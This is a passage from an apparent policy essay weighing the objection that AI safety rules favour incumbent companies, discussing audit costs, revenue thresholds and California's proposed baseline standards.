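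Critics object that such rules favour incumbents. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The objection has some merit, because a rich company can pay for audits and lawyers more easily than a new rival can, and a company that helps write the standard may write one it already meets. A few firms may also do most of the audits, as happened under the hiring law. The risk of favouring incumbents would grow if California applied its proposed baseline standards to all AI companies, not just the largest.

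The revenue threshold in the present laws limits costs for newcomers, but it also exempts some frontier developers from fines. It might be better to require testing based on what a model can do, and have the state pay for smaller companies' tests. Weak disclosure rules can also favour incumbents. If every company writes its own safety standard, a well-known developer can rely on its reputation, while a careful newcomer has no independent test results to show.
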